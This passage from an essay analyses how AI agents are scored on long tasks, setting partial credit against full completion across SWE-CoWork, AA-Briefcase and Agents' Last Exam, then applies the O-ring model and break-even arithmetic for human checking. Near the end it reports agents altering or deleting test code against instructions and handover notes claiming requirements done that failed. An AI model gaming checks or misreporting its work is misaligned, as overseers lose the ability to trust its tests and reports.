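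Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about model size in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported that language models suddenly acquired abilities such as arithmetic once they were large enough, but they had counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the same models improved smoothly with size. Those models are long obsolete, but the reasoning also applies to task length. The drop on longer tasks can still matter to the user, since a payment to an account number with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account.

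The figures here assume that the agent's misses are independent, as did those for the eight subtasks of the accounts close. The table compares these figures with the two extremes.

| Share of requirements met | Full completion if misses are spread as evenly as possible | If misses are independent | If all misses fall in the same assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
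| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |

An agent that meets 95% of requirements on 20-requirement assignments misses an average of one per assignment. It completes no assignments if it misses exactly one requirement in each, but it completes 19 out of 20 if all its misses fall in the same assignment. Real agents' misses are probably somewhere between independent and fully concentrated in a few assignments, because some assignments are harder than others. For example, an agent that meets 99% of requirements on half of its assignments and 81% on the other half averages 90%. It completes 42% of its assignments, compared with 12% if it had an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement.

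Dependence between subtasks also makes failures cluster. An agent that misreads the brief at the start may miss most of the requirements, while one that reads it correctly may meet them all. For a given average score, clustering raises the full-completion rate, so neither figure can be calculated from the other without knowing how much the failures cluster.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) shows that the same work can pass or fail depending on the scoring rule. Its 46 command-line tasks give partial credit, and the paper reports how many tasks each model passed at three thresholds. At 95% of the credit, Grok 4.5 did best, passing 13 tasks. At 100%, most models passed none.

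Requiring work to pass every check also compounds marking errors. If each of 20 checks independently has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting good work, about 18% of perfect deliverables will fail.

### Three tests of whole assignments

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) tested coding agents as employees of a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments uses a different open-source project. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article about the study, the agent gets a note of about 200 words and eight hours to work. It has to find the requirements on a project board, in documents and old chats, and by asking colleagues, about six of whom have information it needs. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

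GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, although each passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour. None of the other nine models completed more than one assignment.

AA-Briefcase is closer to ordinary office work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks from four projects that each last several weeks, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. The agent must produce work such as financial models and board presentations from nearly 2,000 files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of them contradictory. Correctness is graded with an expert rubric, while analysis and presentation are judged by comparing two models' submissions. Agents do each task in a separate run without their earlier submissions, so a mistake in one task can't carry over into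 later ones, as it could in a real project.

At the launch in June, Claude Fable 5 had the best score but met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with 1,811 Elo points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,781. Elo points compare models with one another, so they don't show how far the 3% has risen since June.

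*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the widest of the three benchmarks, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The tasks came from more than 250 experts, who supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks. One example of the intended kind of task is moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Programs do nearly all the marking. On the public tasks, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0%. On the hardest tier, the average for all agents was below 1%, and the best ones completed one task out of 38. These results also date from June, and newer models have come out since.

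| Test | Agent | Partial score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 7.9% |
| SWE-CoWork | Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 6.9% |
| SWE-CoWork | Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tier | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Agents' Last Exam, middle tier | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 0% |

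Codex's partial score on the easiest tier is almost the same as the two leaders' scores on SWE-CoWork, but Codex completed about five times as large a share of the work. One reason may be that SWE-CoWork's assignments have more separate requirements. Another possible reason is that, on many tasks, Sun and colleagues set the whole score to zero if the agent fails an essential condition. This lowers the average without changing the number of perfect results, much as clustering does.

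Agents can also rank differently on the two scores. Sun and colleagues built a simple scaffold, ALE-Claw, and ran GPT-5.5 in it. On the easiest tier, its partial score of 67.4% was higher than Codex's, but its full-completion rate of 32.8% was lower. The difference in completions is only three or four tasks, so chance could explain it.

A test by the payments company Stripe found the same gap, though the figures here come only from a news report. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that coding agents scored 78.1% on average when they connected software to Stripe's payment system, but only 29.4% of runs passed every check.

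### What kept the work from being finished

Scattered facts had hurt teams of agents in the clinic scenarios, so missing information seemed a likely cause of failure in SWE-CoWork too. Lei and colleagues tested this by giving two models the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's share of passed tests rose from 63% to almost 79%, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at eight.

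Cornelißen concludes that asking questions can't be the whole problem. That is right, because Astra still failed a fifth of the tests when it knew everything. The unchanged number of completions is weaker evidence. With 20 independent requirements, going from 63% to 79% would raise full completion from about 0.01% to 0.9%, which nobody could detect in 101 assignments. Better information can bring an agent much closer to finishing without adding a single finished assignment. (The eight completions are also far more than independence would allow, so Astra's failures must cluster, unless the typical assignment has only five or six requirements.)

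The researchers examined Claude Opus 5.5 more closely and found that it fell short at every stage. The agent sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never asked again. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed at the coding stage, even though the agent knew what to build. In 49 runs, it stopped before the work was finished.

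These details need some caution because one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues and another, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour. Real colleagues might volunteer more or remind the agent of a promised answer. The weakest agents also failed for a much simpler reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent almost no messages to colleagues, so it learned less than 2% of what they knew.

In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that weaker models tended to miss relevant files, submit unusable files or deliver nothing. Stronger models more often overlooked requirements, including some buried in the source files. Unfinished or incorrect analysis was common at all levels.

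The best group of models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. This supports the view that agents have trouble combining information. But these models also failed about 45% of the criteria that needed only the prompt, so scattered information explains the smaller part of their failures.

Sun and colleagues reached a different diagnosis when they sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. A third of the public tasks mainly require graphical software, but agents often wrote an improvised script instead of using the professional program. Few runs hit the five-hour limit. An agent that starts with the wrong method may fail most of the requirements together,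 so these errors would cluster more than the forgotten details in SWE-CoWork.

### When one mistake spoils the whole

Defenders of the strict score argue that most deliverables are useful only if every part is correct. In the accounts close, an agent whose only mistake is a duplicated invoice gets seven of the eight subtasks right. A partial score that weights subtasks equally would give it 88%, even though the managers receive a wrong profit figure.

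The economist Michael Kremer (1993) built a model of such work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Leaving out equipment and other capital, a firm with n tasks, each done by one worker, produces

output = B × n × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the output per worker when everything goes perfectly, and each q is the quality of one task, between 0 and 1. Since the qualities multiply, excellent work on one task can't make up for bad work on another, and output is zero if any q is zero.

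Better work on one task is also worth more when the other tasks go well. Suppose seven subtasks of the close are each right 95% of the time, so all seven are right 70% of the time. Raising the eighth from 90% to 100% then adds seven percentage points to the chance of a correct close. If the other seven were each right only 70% of the time, the same improvement would add less than one point. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together, and why small differences in skill could lead to large income differences between countries. It also means that an unreliable agent does the most damage in a team whose other members are very reliable.

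In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to AI and add that a worker has limited time and does each task better when she can spend longer on it. If a machine takes over some tasks, she can concentrate on the rest.

As an invented example, suppose the bookkeeper has eight hours for the eight subtasks of the close, and her chance of an error in a subtask is 5% if she spends one hour on it and 2.5% if she spends two. Alone, she gets the whole close right 66% of the time. If an agent does four subtasks with a 5% error rate and she spends two hours on each of the others, the figure rises to 74%. The close would be less reliable than when she worked alone only if the agent's error rate exceeded about 7%. Partial automation can therefore make the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that estimates that add up the tasks a machine could do will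 overstate how many workers it displaces.

Some evaluators give no credit to work that is mostly right but has a serious flaw. Sun and colleagues give none for instructions to a cutting machine if the tool would collide with something, even if the rest of the shape is accurate. In Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, a document that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented fact or source that matters to the case. That seems fair, because a lawyer who files such a document could be in serious trouble.

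The O-ring model leaves out repair, however. A bookkeeper can correct an invoice until the report goes out, whereas nobody could replace the shuttle's seal after launch. Kremer also allows a second reading of q, in which a quality of 0.95 means that the product keeps 95% of its value every time, so a small fault slightly reduces that value instead of destroying it. Whether nearly finished work is worthless therefore depends on whether somebody can find the fault in time and how much it costs to fix.

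### When a person checks the result

When an agent works autonomously, the full-completion rate is the natural score, because nobody repairs the work before it is used. Most employers would have a person check the work first, and in that case a low success rate may be good enough.

Let W be the time a person needs to do the job herself, v the time she needs to check the agent's version, and p the chance that the agent's version is right. She always spends v. If the work is wrong, she throws it away and does the job herself, so her average time is v + (1 − p)W. Delegation saves time when this is less than W, which simplifies to

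p > v/W

Suppose a bookkeeper takes eight hours to close the month's accounts and one hour to check an agent's attempt. If she has to redo the whole job whenever the agent fails, it saves her time only if it succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. At 50%, she spends five hours on average and saves three. At 8%, roughly the rate of the leading models on SWE-CoWork, she would lose an average of 22 minutes each month.

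The rule favours work that is slow to produce and quick to check. Bun's existing test suite let Sumner check the agents' work quickly, so he could use agents whose first attempts contained thousands of errors. If the bookkeeper needed six hours to check the close properly, the agent would have to succeed 75% of the time.

#### Fees and missed errors

The agent's fee also raises the break-even. Fable 5 cost a little over $31 per AA-Briefcase task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about four cents. If the bookkeeper's time costs $62 an hour, a $31 fee equals half an hour of it, and the break-even rises from 12.5% to 1.5/8, or about 19%. A fixed fee raises the break-even more for short jobs. On a one-hour subtask that takes 15 minutes to check, the same $31 would raise it from 25% to 75%.

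Errors that get past the check can cost far more than the fee. Suppose the bookkeeper finds a share d of the failures, and each one she misses eventually costs U hours to put right, including the damage it does. Suppose also that she can repair a faulty close in R hours without redoing it. With the fee f converted into hours, delegation saves time when

v + f + (1 − p) × (d × R + (1 − d) × U) < W

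The table adds these costs one at a time. In the first three rows, she redoes any close she finds wrong, so R = W = 8.

| Assumptions for an eight-hour close | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| One hour of checking, no fee, every failure found | 12.5% |
| Also a fee worth half an hour | 19% |
| Also, she misses 10% of failures, at 40 hours each | 42% |
| Also, she repairs a faulty close in two hours | none |
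| As above, but a missed failure costs 200 hours | 70% |

The fourth row has no minimum success rate. Even an agent that never produced a correct close would save the bookkeeper 42 minutes a month on average, because its drafts would be so quick to repair. This row is the strongest argument for counting partial progress. But in the last row, quick repairs hardly help, because the loss comes from mistakes that nobody repairs. The calculation also assumes that the bookkeeper makes no mistakes herself. If she would sometimes enter an invoice twice, the agent's missed errors should count only to the extent that they exceed hers.

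#### Finding what needs repair

A partial score is a poor guide to repair time. A developer who receives code that passes 63% of the tests may have far more than 37% of the work left, because the agent probably did the easier parts. She also has to find out which parts are wrong. In SWE-CoWork, Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as done in its handover notes, but 255 (31%) failed their tests, so a colleague who trusted the notes would have looked for the faults in the wrong places.

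Tests can also become unreliable because agents alter them. Agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments whose instructions prohibited changes to existing tests. The researchers used private tests that the agents couldn't alter, but a company that relies on the tests in its own code would need to check whether the agent has changed them.

Errors may also become harder to find as agents improve. The weaker models' typical faults in AA-Briefcase, such as an unusable file, are obvious, while a missed requirement from an old email is harder to notice. If a new model raised the success rate from 50% to 70%, but the checker found only 60% of its failures instead of 90%, undetected failures would rise from 5% to 12% of all jobs. The new model could then be too risky for work where mistakes do serious harm, though still worth using where they do little.

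### One success rate for many jobs

The break-even rule requires the agent's success rate on the particular job. An average across many jobs can be misleading because agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task, as METR's repeated runs showed. Snowflake, which sells its own agent software, gives recent figures in *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents*. Running in that software, Claude Opus 5 completed 73.8% of 103 tasks on an average run and 64.1% on all three runs. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have completed only 40% on all three. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports an older result with the same pattern. GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks for a shop on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts, compared with 2% under the same assumptions.

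A manager can use this consistency to save more time than she would by giving the agent every job. Suppose a department has ten different monthly jobs that each take eight hours to do and one hour to check, and an agent always succeeds at two of them and always fails at the other eight. Its average success rate of 20% is above the break-even of 12.5%, so giving it all ten jobs reduces the department's work from 80 hours to 74. After a month or two, the manager knows which two jobs the agent can do, and giving it only those reduces the work to 66 hours.
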